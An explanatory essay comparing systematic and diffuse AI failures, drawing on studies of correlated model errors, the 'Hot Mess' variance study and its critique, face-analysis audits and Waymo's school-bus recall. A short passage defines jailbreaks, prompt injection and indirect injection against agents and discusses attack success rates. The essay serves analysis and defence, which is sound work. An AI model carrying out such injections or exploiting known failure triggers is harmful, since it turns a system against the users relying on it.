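# Are systematic AI failures easier to fix than diffuse ones, or easier to exploit?

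## What are systematic and diffuse failures?

A systematic failure of an AI system is an error that recurs whenever a particular condition is present. For example, a driving system might overlook bicycles whenever a parked car hides part of the frame. Diffuse failures are errors scattered across inputs, or across repeated runs, with no known condition in common. For example, a chatbot might get a date wrong in one answer and a sum wrong in another, with no apparent link between them.

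People disagree about which kind of failure is better to have. One view is that systematic failures are better, because people can look for the condition that triggers them, find it and repair the underlying cause. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan has argued something close to this about biased algorithms. The opposing view is that anyone who learns which condition reliably produces an error can cause that error on purpose. Diffuse failures would then be safer, at least against an attacker, because they have no such condition to exploit.

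A systematic failure could be both easier to fix and easier to exploit than a diffuse one. Which matters more depends a good deal on what "systematic" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

### Concentrated, repeatable, shared

A model's errors can be concentrated in one describable set of inputs. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set a slice, a group of examples that share an attribute. In one of its examples, models trained to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays learned to look for the chest drains that doctors often use to treat the condition. The models then made frequent errors on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. The paper defines a model as underperforming on a slice when its accuracy inside the slice is lower than its accuracy outside by more than a chosen margin, which Eyuboglu and colleagues set at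 ten percentage points for the models they trained themselves.

Investigators can miss a slice even when it is describable. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings in which they already knew the bad slice, then ran automated search methods on them. Their own method identified the slice in 36% of settings, and earlier methods did so in at most 23%. So whether a failure counts as diffuse depends partly on what investigators know so far. Some errors that look scattered today probably share a condition that nobody has identified.

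An error can also be repeatable, meaning that the same input produces it on every run. Errors in conventional software mostly are, but those in language models may not be, because the models usually pick words by weighted chance. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero for all 15 models they tested, to make the answers reproducible. This is sensible for ranking models, but it hides the difference between questions a model always gets wrong and questions it would get wrong only on some runs.

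*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares errors across models. Each model answers every question in five independent runs, and the researchers pair each run of one model with each run of another, which gives 25 pairings per question. Among the pairings in which at least one model is wrong, they count how often both give the same wrong answer. A model's five runs can show whether it repeats its own mistake, while the pairings show whether a different model makes it too.

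The remaining sense is that an error is shared by many copies of a model or by many models. Copies of one model share its errors by default, but separately built models also share more errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after allowing for a common developer or architecture. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the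 questions that both got wrong.

A failure can be systematic in one of these senses and diffuse in another. A model might misread tax questions on half its runs and get nearly everything else right. Its errors are concentrated, but you can't predict which runs will fail. Another model might fail on the same thousand unrelated inputs every time, so its errors are repeatable but don't fall in any group of inputs you could describe.

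Models can also share errors that don't fall into a describable slice. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, a 2026 study of OpenAI and Anthropic models, reports that all four models tested gave wrong answers to the same six of 46 difficult science questions. Those six questions may have nothing in common except that all four models fail on them. The sample is small, the comparison is exploratory, and flawed questions are one possible explanation, so the example illustrates a possibility more than it shows how common such errors are.

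### The engineers' definition

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment whose malfunction can injure people. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, repeats the standard's definition of a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" (*systematic failure*, 2014). Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate such a failure. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, uses almost the same words (ISO, 2018).

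Both standards contrast systematic failure with random hardware failure, in which a part degrades and fails at an unpredictable time. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes random failure more bluntly: "It means that your kit breaks." IEC 61508 classifies every failure of a safety-related system as one or the other. Software does not wear out, so a neural network's scattered mistakes would count as systematic, along with its concentrated ones. The engineers' category is therefore much wider than the one discussed here, and conclusions about one may not hold for the other.

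Still, the definition already contains the optimistic claim, because saying that only a design change can eliminate a failure supposes that some design change would. Lundteigen and Rausand, who teach reliability engineering at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, conclude in *Failures and Failure Classification* that a properly corrected systematic failure will in theory never come back. "Properly" and "in theory" are important qualifiers, because the definition doesn't guarantee that the right change is easy to make or that anyone knows what it is.

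The pessimistic claim appears a few lines later in the same standard, in a note that Ladkin quotes: "A systematic failure can be induced by simulating the failure cause." This lets a test engineer reproduce the failure on the bench, but an attacker can use the same method to cause it deliberately.

Lundteigen and Rausand also explain how a deterministic fault can appear random. A mistake in design or installation lies dormant until a triggering condition occurs, and if the condition occurs at random, so does the failure. According to another of the standard's notes, engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures reasonably well, but not the rate of systematic ones, because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them. An error rate measured in ordinary use has the same weakness, because it depends on how often the trigger occurs, and an adversary can make it occur every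 time.

### Hard to identify, easy to exploit

The engineers' picture fits machine learning less well when it comes to repair. In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Hoffman (2022) write that machine-learning vulnerabilities are "often harder to identify precisely, but they can be easy to exploit." Their reason is that a model is shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic. A programmer can often close a conventional security hole by changing a few lines of code, but a trained model rarely has a local mistake to correct.

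They support this with results from a contest to make image classifiers resistant to subtle, deliberately added noise. The winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. The noise still made it misclassify images more than half the time.

The CSET statement doesn't show that machine-learning vulnerabilities are harder to fix than diffuse errors, because Lohn and Hoffman compare them with vulnerabilities in traditional software. They also qualify their claim about exploitation. They write that attacks that work in a laboratory tend to be brittle. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from a recognition system could fail if the shading in a single video frame reveals the launcher. Some weaknesses are also not shared between systems. A phone's face-unlock model adapts to its owner, so an input that deceives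 one phone may not deceive another.

### The vocabulary of attack

The noisy images in that contest are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes inputs altered to cause other misbehaviour besides wrong labels. Language models brought further attacks. A jailbreak is an input from the user that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection exploits the way an application combines trusted instructions and untrusted text in a single input. In indirect prompt injection, which matters most for AI agents (programs that take actions for a user), an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the agent follows them against its user's interest.

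Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its failures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. Developers can use the findings to make a patch, which is a change to a deployed system that removes a known failure. They can also use them for adversarial training, which the report describes as constructing inputs designed to make the model fail, then training the model to recognise and handle them. An adaptive attacker watches or probes the resulting defence and changes the attack in response. An attack transfers if it was developed on one system and also works on another. The shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured give some reason to expect that attacks might transfer.

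The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the system fail in the intended way. This rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate for prompt injection at about 50% when an attacker gets ten attempts, which is very different from 50% on a single attempt.

### Two systems with the same error rate

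Suppose two systems each fail on 1,000 of 100,000 test inputs. One system's failures are clustered. It fails on every input that shows a certain feature, such as a partly hidden bicycle, and on no others. The other system's failures are scattered at random. A benchmark that reports only overall accuracy would score both at 99%.

"At random" could mean that the system fails on the same 1,000 arbitrary inputs in every run, or that it has an independent 1% chance of failing each time it processes any input.

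| | Clustered | Scattered, same inputs every run | Scattered, fresh chance every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that one successful repair removes | 1,000 | 1 | none; no particular input is at fault |
| Success of one blind attack | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Success of one informed attack | 100% | 100%, by replaying a known failure | 1% |
| Error rate after a majority vote of three runs | 1% | 1% | about 0.03% |

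A repair to the clustered system can be a class-level fix, which removes the cause behind the whole family of failures and takes the error rate from 1% to zero. The same effort spent on one input in the scattered system is an instance-level patch, which takes the rate from 1% to 0.999%. On these numbers, the optimists are right that systematic failures are easier to fix, because the same effort reduces the error rate a thousand times as much.

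An attacker's advantage against the clustered system comes entirely from knowing the feature, and the repairer's comes from the same knowledge. An attacker who knows the feature and can produce it defeats that system on the first attempt, while one who picks inputs blindly succeeds once in a hundred attempts against either system. A lot therefore depends on who learns of the feature first and how quickly they can act.

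As the middle column shows, scattered errors can still be exploited. An attacker who finds one failing input by chance can reuse it on every copy of the system without knowing why it works. Patching that input stops the reuse but leaves 999 other failing inputs. Errors give an attacker nothing to reuse only if they are diffuse across runs as well as across inputs.

Running the system three times and taking the majority answer is also a simple way to reduce those errors without diagnosing them. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least two of the three go wrong is about 0.03%, so voting removes some 97% of the failures. Voting doesn't reduce the failures in the other two columns, because all three runs fail together. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, and Lundteigen and Rausand note that a systematic fault replicated across supposedly redundant units produces one.

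Real repairs are rarely as complete as the one in the table. Suppose the fix for the clustered system works on 900 of the 1,000 inputs that show the feature. The everyday error rate drops tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%. But an attacker who knows the feature and picks at random among those 1,000 inputs still succeeds on one attempt in ten, which is ten times the success rate of picking at random from all inputs before the repair.

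## How much AI error is systematic?

Majority voting helps only with errors that change from one run to the next, so its value depends on how many of a model's errors vary this way. There is some reason to expect that many do. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that language models' mistakes, unlike people's, come at seemingly random times and don't cluster around particular topics. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to being bad at calculus. A model might be as likely to slip on a calculus question as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds just as confident when it is wrong. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question repeatedly, in slightly different ways, and combining the answers.

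This view combines a claim about runs with a claim about topics, and either could be true without the other.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the variation between runs. They used a standard tool from statistics, the bias-variance decomposition, which splits error into a consistent part and a scattered part:

error = bias² + variance

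Bias is the distance between the right answer and the model's average answer. Variance is the spread of the answers around that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by retraining a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and ran it repeatedly on the same question. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is inconsistent.

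Suppose two models each answer a four-option question ten times, and the correct answer is A. Both are right four times. On the other six runs, the steady model always picks B, while the scattered model picks B, C and D twice each. One version of the measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's answer and the right one across all four options. A correct answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2, so both models have an average error of 1.2.

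| | Steady model | Scattered model |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.4 A, 0.6 B | 0.4 A, 0.2 B, 0.2 C, 0.2 D |
| Bias² | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 | 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48 |
| Variance | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Most common answer | B (wrong) | A (right) |

The two models have the same accuracy, but a vote over the ten runs gives the right answer for the scattered model and the wrong one for the steady model. Voting makes the steady model's result worse, because a single run had a 40% chance of being right.

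### Reasoning length and model size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, all from 2025 or earlier. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software, checked by automated tests) and a set of safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they ran each question three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt.

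The clearest finding was that variance made up a larger share of the models' error on questions where they wrote more intermediate reasoning before answering. On SWE-bench, this share also rose with the number of actions the models took. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors varied considerably more.

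A post on the forum LessWrong, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, offers another explanation for that comparison. A long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can, in which case the result would reflect the questions rather than the models. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about how models think, but it matters less to an engineer who only wants to know whether rerunning a long task is likely to give a different result.

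The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but more scattered on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment with small models trained to imitate an optimisation procedure step by step, increasing model size reduced bias much faster than variance. In a revised summary on Anthropic's research blog, Hägele and colleagues call the overall relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

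### What averaging removes

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Bias did not change, but variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, so an average of 32 answers has about 3% of the variance of a single answer.

Removing the bias would require finding its cause, whereas nobody had to work out why o4-mini got any of the questions wrong. This weakens the case that systematic failures are easier to fix than diffuse ones.

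Averaging 32 answers takes about 32 times as much computation as producing one, and it only works if the answers can be combined. An agent that has already deleted a file can't usually go back and try the task again. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that averaging is impractical for such actions. Unfortunately, they also found that errors were most scattered in long sequences of actions.

Models also differ in which kind of error they have. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probabilities that seven frontier models assign to related statements obey the law of total probability. Under that law, the chance of rain tomorrow must equal a weighted average of the chance of rain if the wind changes and the chance if it doesn't. For one model, GLM, the discrepancies scattered around zero as the question wording changed, so averaging several samples would remove most of them. Averaging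 would not remove a persistent lean in one direction, which the paper calls the more serious failure for systems that build on such judgments.

### A dispute over the measure

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026), Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues re-analysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and challenged its finding on model size. They object to how the main version of the measure treats single-letter answers. That version uses a geometric average, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. With single-letter answers, this gives nearly all the weight to the most common letter. If that letter is correct, the bias is zero and all the error counts as variance, however rarely the model errs.

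Graham and colleagues ran made-up vote counts through the original code. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1.000, the maximum. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scores 0.125. A model that spreads its votes evenly over three options scores 0.940, slightly less than a model that leans towards the right answer.

Over a set of questions, the measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to each question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers two questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer to the first question every time and gets the second wrong three times. Three answers differ from the most common one and 13 are wrong, for a score of 0.23. A larger model always gets the first question right and gets the second wrong once. One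 answer differs and one is wrong, for a score of 1. The larger model is more accurate and changes its answer less often, yet its score is about four times as high. Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone can produce the trend with model size.

They also applied four other measures to the same data: how spread out the answers are, how often two runs disagree, how often a run departs from the most common answer, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On GPQA and on the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.

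Switching to the Brier score doesn't solve the problem. For a model that alternates between the right answer and one wrong answer, the Brier version of error-incoherence equals the share of runs it gets right. The steady model in the table scored 0.4 because it was right 40% of the time, and a model that was right 90% of the time would score 0.9.

So the data may show that a larger share of larger models' remaining errors is scattered, which is what Hägele and colleagues defined their measure to capture, but they don't show that larger models are more erratic. An earlier exchange concerned the same distinction. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blogger who writes as RobertM imagined a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. It would hardly ever go wrong, but its error-incoherence would be very high. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors,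 replied that the measure describes what the remaining errors look like, not how many there are. Another co-author conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing word for it. As of early December, Hägele and colleagues had apparently not replied publicly to the October re-measurement.

The share is close to the right measure for choosing between voting and diagnosis. When a model's most common answer is correct, voting over enough reruns removes all of the error. The measure is less useful when the most common answer is wrong. Its main version would give the steady model about 0.67, which makes voting look promising when it would do harm.

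The finding on reasoning length holds up better. The commercial models in those tests reported a probability for each option, so the objection about single letters doesn't directly apply to them. The effect that Graham and colleagues describe raises the score where accuracy is high, and accuracy was lower on the questions with long reasoning. The effect would therefore tend to hide the rise in scatter on those questions rather than create it.

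Graham and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, on 175 questions chosen to be clear and to have high stakes or an obvious good answer. They asked each of 16 models every question 20 times. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible with one another on 71% to 94% of the questions. A model this consistent would probably repeat a mistaken view if it had one, though questions with obvious answers are weak evidence of how models fail on hard problems.

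### Errors that models share

Averaging one model's answers can't remove its consistent errors. Polling several models could, if the other models don't make the same errors, but Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer.

On questions about Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some of that gap must come from giving weaker models an equal vote. Still, at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so on 14.1% of questions the majority vote was wrong even though at least one model had the correct answer.

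*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 frontier models in one pool were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one test and on six of 200 in a harder one, or about 3% each time. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those questions right. Researchers usually report the average correlation between pairs of models, which predicts far fewer of these joint failures. Models can therefore look fairly independent in pairs and still all fail on the same few questions. The 3% is a rough figure because the counts are low and errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

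Choosing models from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. On the RewardBench benchmark, the errors of frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07, but the frontier judges were more accurate, so making a panel more independent meant including less accurate models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example where this can be worthwhile. A mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% correctly answers a question that a group averaging 81%, made up mostly of GPT models, gets wrong. The same paper finds that adding models eventually stops helping, because some of the difficulty is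 common to all of them.

Shared errors also make agreement between models a poor sign of safety. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models on medical questions. When the models answered from memory, all three gave the same wrong answer on an average of 5.9% of questions. Many of the groups' high-risk errors were unanimous, so a hospital that relied on disagreement to flag doubtful answers would have missed them.

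Models' errors are also correlated outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is loose.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not every shared rejection was a mistake.

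### Random on one question, clustered across many

These studies count against the idea that models' mistakes are independent accidents, but most of them don't test whether the mistakes cluster by topic.

Hägele and colleagues provide some evidence of another kind of clustering. Models were less accurate on questions that drew out long reasoning, and different models tended to reason at length about the same questions. The difficulty labels that people had given the GPQA questions were a poor guide to which questions drew out long reasoning, and average reasoning length was similar across the three hardest labels. This might be why Schneier and Sanders see no pattern. Errors could concentrate on questions that are hard for models and still look random to a person who expects them to follow human ideas of difficulty.

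Errors can vary randomly between runs and still cluster on one type of question. For example, suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 100 of which involve converting dates between calendars. Each time a model takes the test, it has a 60% chance of giving a particular wrong answer to each calendar question and a 1% chance of error on each of the other 900. We would expect 69 errors per run, 60 of them on the calendar questions.

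If the model answers every question three times and takes the majority answer, the expected errors on the other 900 questions drop from nine to fewer than one. On the calendar questions they rise from 60 to about 65, because the wrong answer is the more common one, and more runs would raise them further. Voting removes nearly all the scattered errors without anyone studying them, but the remaining errors will persist until someone notices what those 100 questions have in common.

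## Can systematic failures be found and fixed when nobody is attacking?

Mullainathan (2019) argues in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* that a shared cause of error is easier to notice and correct in algorithms than in people. He compares two of his own studies of racial discrimination.

In a 2004 study, Sendhil Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of which carried a distinctively Black name. Applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more calls for interview. In October 2019, Mullainathan published a study with Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and Christine Vogeli of an algorithm that US health systems use to decide which patients should get extra help. The algorithm has affected roughly 100 million people.

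The algorithm was meant to find the sickest patients, but its designers measured sickness by health spending because spending data were the easiest to get. The US spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Suppose two patients are equally ill, and the algorithm correctly predicts that the health system will spend $10,000 on the white patient next year and $8,000 on the Black patient. If extra help goes to everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000, only the white patient gets it. A more accurate model would have the same bias, because the designers chose to predict spending instead of sickness.

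Mullainathan and his co-authors calculated that removing the bias would more than double the number of Black patients who received extra help.

The résumé study took much more work than the audit of the algorithm. Its researchers spent months collecting advertisements every day, faxing applications, setting up telephone numbers and waiting for employers to ring before they had any data to analyse. The audit was a statistical exercise. Its researchers took the algorithm's output for each of several hundred thousand patients and compared the results for Black and white patients who were equally sick.

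The algorithm's bias was also easier to fix than hiring managers' biases. The researchers and the algorithm's manufacturer each built a prototype without the bias. The researchers also offered health systems free help building a replacement, and many accepted. Hiring managers can't be updated in a comparable way, and training people to recognise their implicit biases seems to have a modest effect at best.

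This is good evidence that some systematic failures are easy to fix, but Mullainathan compares algorithms with people, not systematic errors in algorithms with diffuse ones. The résumé study does partly resemble the diffuse case, because it found discrimination on average across many employers without showing that any particular firm was at fault, so there was no single place to make a correction. The health algorithm had one identifiable fault, and its maker was willing to change the product.

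The researchers also had the data they needed, but Mullainathan doesn't assume that future auditors will. He calls for rules requiring companies to store the data used to build and test their algorithms, and for a well-funded regulator with trained auditors to examine them. His article gives no figures for what happened to patients after health systems changed their algorithms.

### Auditing face analysis

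*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) measured commercial products before and after a repair. It followed up *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that classifies a face in a photograph as male or female. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran that audit in May 2017 on products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. They used photographs of members of parliament, chosen so that women and darker-skinned people were well represented. All three products made the most errors on darker-skinned women.

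The auditors sent their results to the companies in December 2017, without naming the other firms, and published the names the following February. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Product | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, 2017 | Gap between worst and best group, 2018 |
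|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 points |

For darker-skinned women, the error rates of the three audited products fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, which the paper's abstract writes as percentages. IBM had the smallest drop, from about 35% to 17%, which removed about half of its errors on this group. Microsoft and Megvii removed most of theirs.

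Reducing errors for the worst-served group did not make the products worse for other people. Error rates for lighter-skinned men were already close to zero and hardly changed, and overall error fell for all three companies. Most of the room for improvement was in one group, which the audit had identified.

Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women was 31.37% and Kairos's was 22.50%, while both made no errors on lighter-skinned men. The audit may not explain the whole difference between these two companies and the audited ones, because Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon or Kairos and could not say how fast the two companies had been improving without an audit. IBM's repaired product was also not far ahead of Kairos's. The audit probably sped up the repairs, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions.

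The measured size of a repair also depends on who tests it and how. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 16.97% in the follow-up audit. IBM counted only the photographs for which its software was more than 99% confident. Leaving out uncertain cases may be reasonable if a customer's system would also ignore them, but a customer who uses every answer will see an error rate closer to the audit's.

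IBM's self-test also raises the possibility that some of the gains were specific to the type of picture the auditors used and would shrink on a different set of faces. The auditors had not given the companies their photographs, but they had published enough detail for a company to recreate the test.

The follow-up also didn't test other tasks. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on one such task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. This shows that better gender classification doesn't guarantee fair face matching. But NIST wasn't measuring the effect of the repairs to IBM's, Microsoft's and Megvii's gender classifiers, so its results don't show that those repairs failed to carry over.

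All three companies kept the details of their changes private. IBM and Microsoft both stressed the importance of training data, which suggests that they added more varied faces. That is a natural fix once auditors have identified a group that the system fails on, but it creates other problems. To improve its data, IBM gathered photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr without giving users a chance to agree to this use of their faces.

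### Searching for an unknown slice

Buolamwini and Gebru chose the groups to compare before they started. Discrimination by race and sex was an obvious thing to check, and each photograph had labels for gender and skin type. For many failures, nobody has guessed the relevant condition or labelled the data for it. For example, an audit of chest X-ray software by age and sex could easily miss that the model relies on the presence of a chest drain.

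Automated slice discovery is an attempt to find such conditions without guessing them first. Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, has three steps:

1. A separate model, trained on images paired with text, converts each test image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar embeddings, and the embedding of a phrase is close to those of the images it describes.
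2. A clustering algorithm groups the images by three things together: their embeddings, their correct labels and the predictions of the model under investigation. The images in a cluster therefore tend to look alike and to go wrong in the same way.
3. The method compares each high-error cluster with a large stock of phrases and returns the ones whose embeddings fit it best.

For a driving system, the second step might produce a cluster of 60 images in which the model missed a bicycle, and the third might return the description "a bicycle behind a parked car". An engineer can then collect more pictures of partly hidden bicycles, measure the error rate on them and add some to the training data.

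The fresh pictures are important because a search through many slices will turn up some that look bad by chance. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% everywhere, so it has no bad slices. If a search examines 1,000 groups of 50 images, the average group will contain 2.5 errors, but we would expect about three groups to contain eight or more by chance, an error rate of at least 16%. Those three would exceed the ten-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues used. An engineer who tried to repair them would be working on a problem that doesn't exist. Testing the model on new images that fit the same descriptions would reveal the mistake, because the error rate would be about 5%.

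Searches also miss real slices when the embedding model doesn't represent the feature that causes the errors, because the affected images won't end up close together. A model trained on holiday photographs and captions may represent little about the position of a tube in an X-ray. A cluster can also be real but have no good description, perhaps because it depends on a mixture of lighting, texture and camera angle that people have no word for.

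Even if engineers can't name what the images in a slice have in common, they can search their stored data for images with similar embeddings and give those images more weight in training. But they can't easily ask a photographer to take more pictures of that kind, and they can't warn users about the condition or tell an operator to avoid it. They will also find it harder to judge whether new data cover the whole problem.

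### A repair to Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had to fix systematic failures on public roads. Its filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describe several of the fixes in detail.

In September 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a school bus, as the law requires, but then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an interaction between existing software and a new release. The existing software kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and had not caused this problem before. The release, dated 20 August, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the existing software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus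 was in the way, and moved it on.

This fits the safety engineers' definition of a systematic failure closely.

Waymo repaired the fault quickly. The first event it later linked to the fault happened on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing school buses, found the cause and wrote a correction. Waymo began installing the correction on 5 November and had updated the whole fleet by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, none of which had to go to a garage. Waymo filed the recall report on 10 December, after finishing the work. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

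So far this supports Mullainathan's point that software is easier to change than people. However, a software update had also introduced the fault and spread it through the fleet. An owner who can correct 3,000 cars in two weeks can also introduce a new fault in all of them just as quickly.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the update. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* says the Austin school district had reported five violations in November and another on 1 December. Some of the November violations may have happened before the car involved received the update, but the December one happened after.

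The best-documented later case happened on 12 January 2026, also in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, an employee in Michigan who advises the cars. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

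The software correction may have worked perfectly here, since the car stopped and stayed stopped until a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo's recall report defined the defect by its cause, which was the priority the software gave to getting out of the way. NHTSA was investigating a behaviour, passing a school bus that was loading or unloading children, whatever the cause. Removing one cause can eliminate the defect Waymo reported and still leave much of the behaviour NHTSA was investigating. Lundteigen and Rausand's claim that a properly corrected systematic failure will never return applies to failures with the same cause, but a car that passes the bus for another reason also puts the children at risk.

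Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. No software update would correct all five drivers. This supports Mullainathan's view, even though the repair fell short in this case. But the human assistant also made a mistake, so the system Waymo needs to repair includes people as well as software.

### Why a count of incidents is not a failure rate

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after November 2025, when Waymo said the software update was complete. The query will examine whether the recall remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

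Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the statement and adds that it could not check the claim. The article also reports that NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

NHTSA's statement does not prove that the repair failed, because the period after the repair was much longer than the period before it. The faulty release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, so the fault was widespread for about nine weeks before the update was complete. Nearly 51 weeks then passed before NHTSA opened the query. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks and 30 in the 51 weeks, 60% of them would have come after the repair, but the average would have fallen from 2.2 a week to 0.6.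 Leaving out 12 weeks of summer holidays, when few school buses run, would raise the second figure only to about 0.8.

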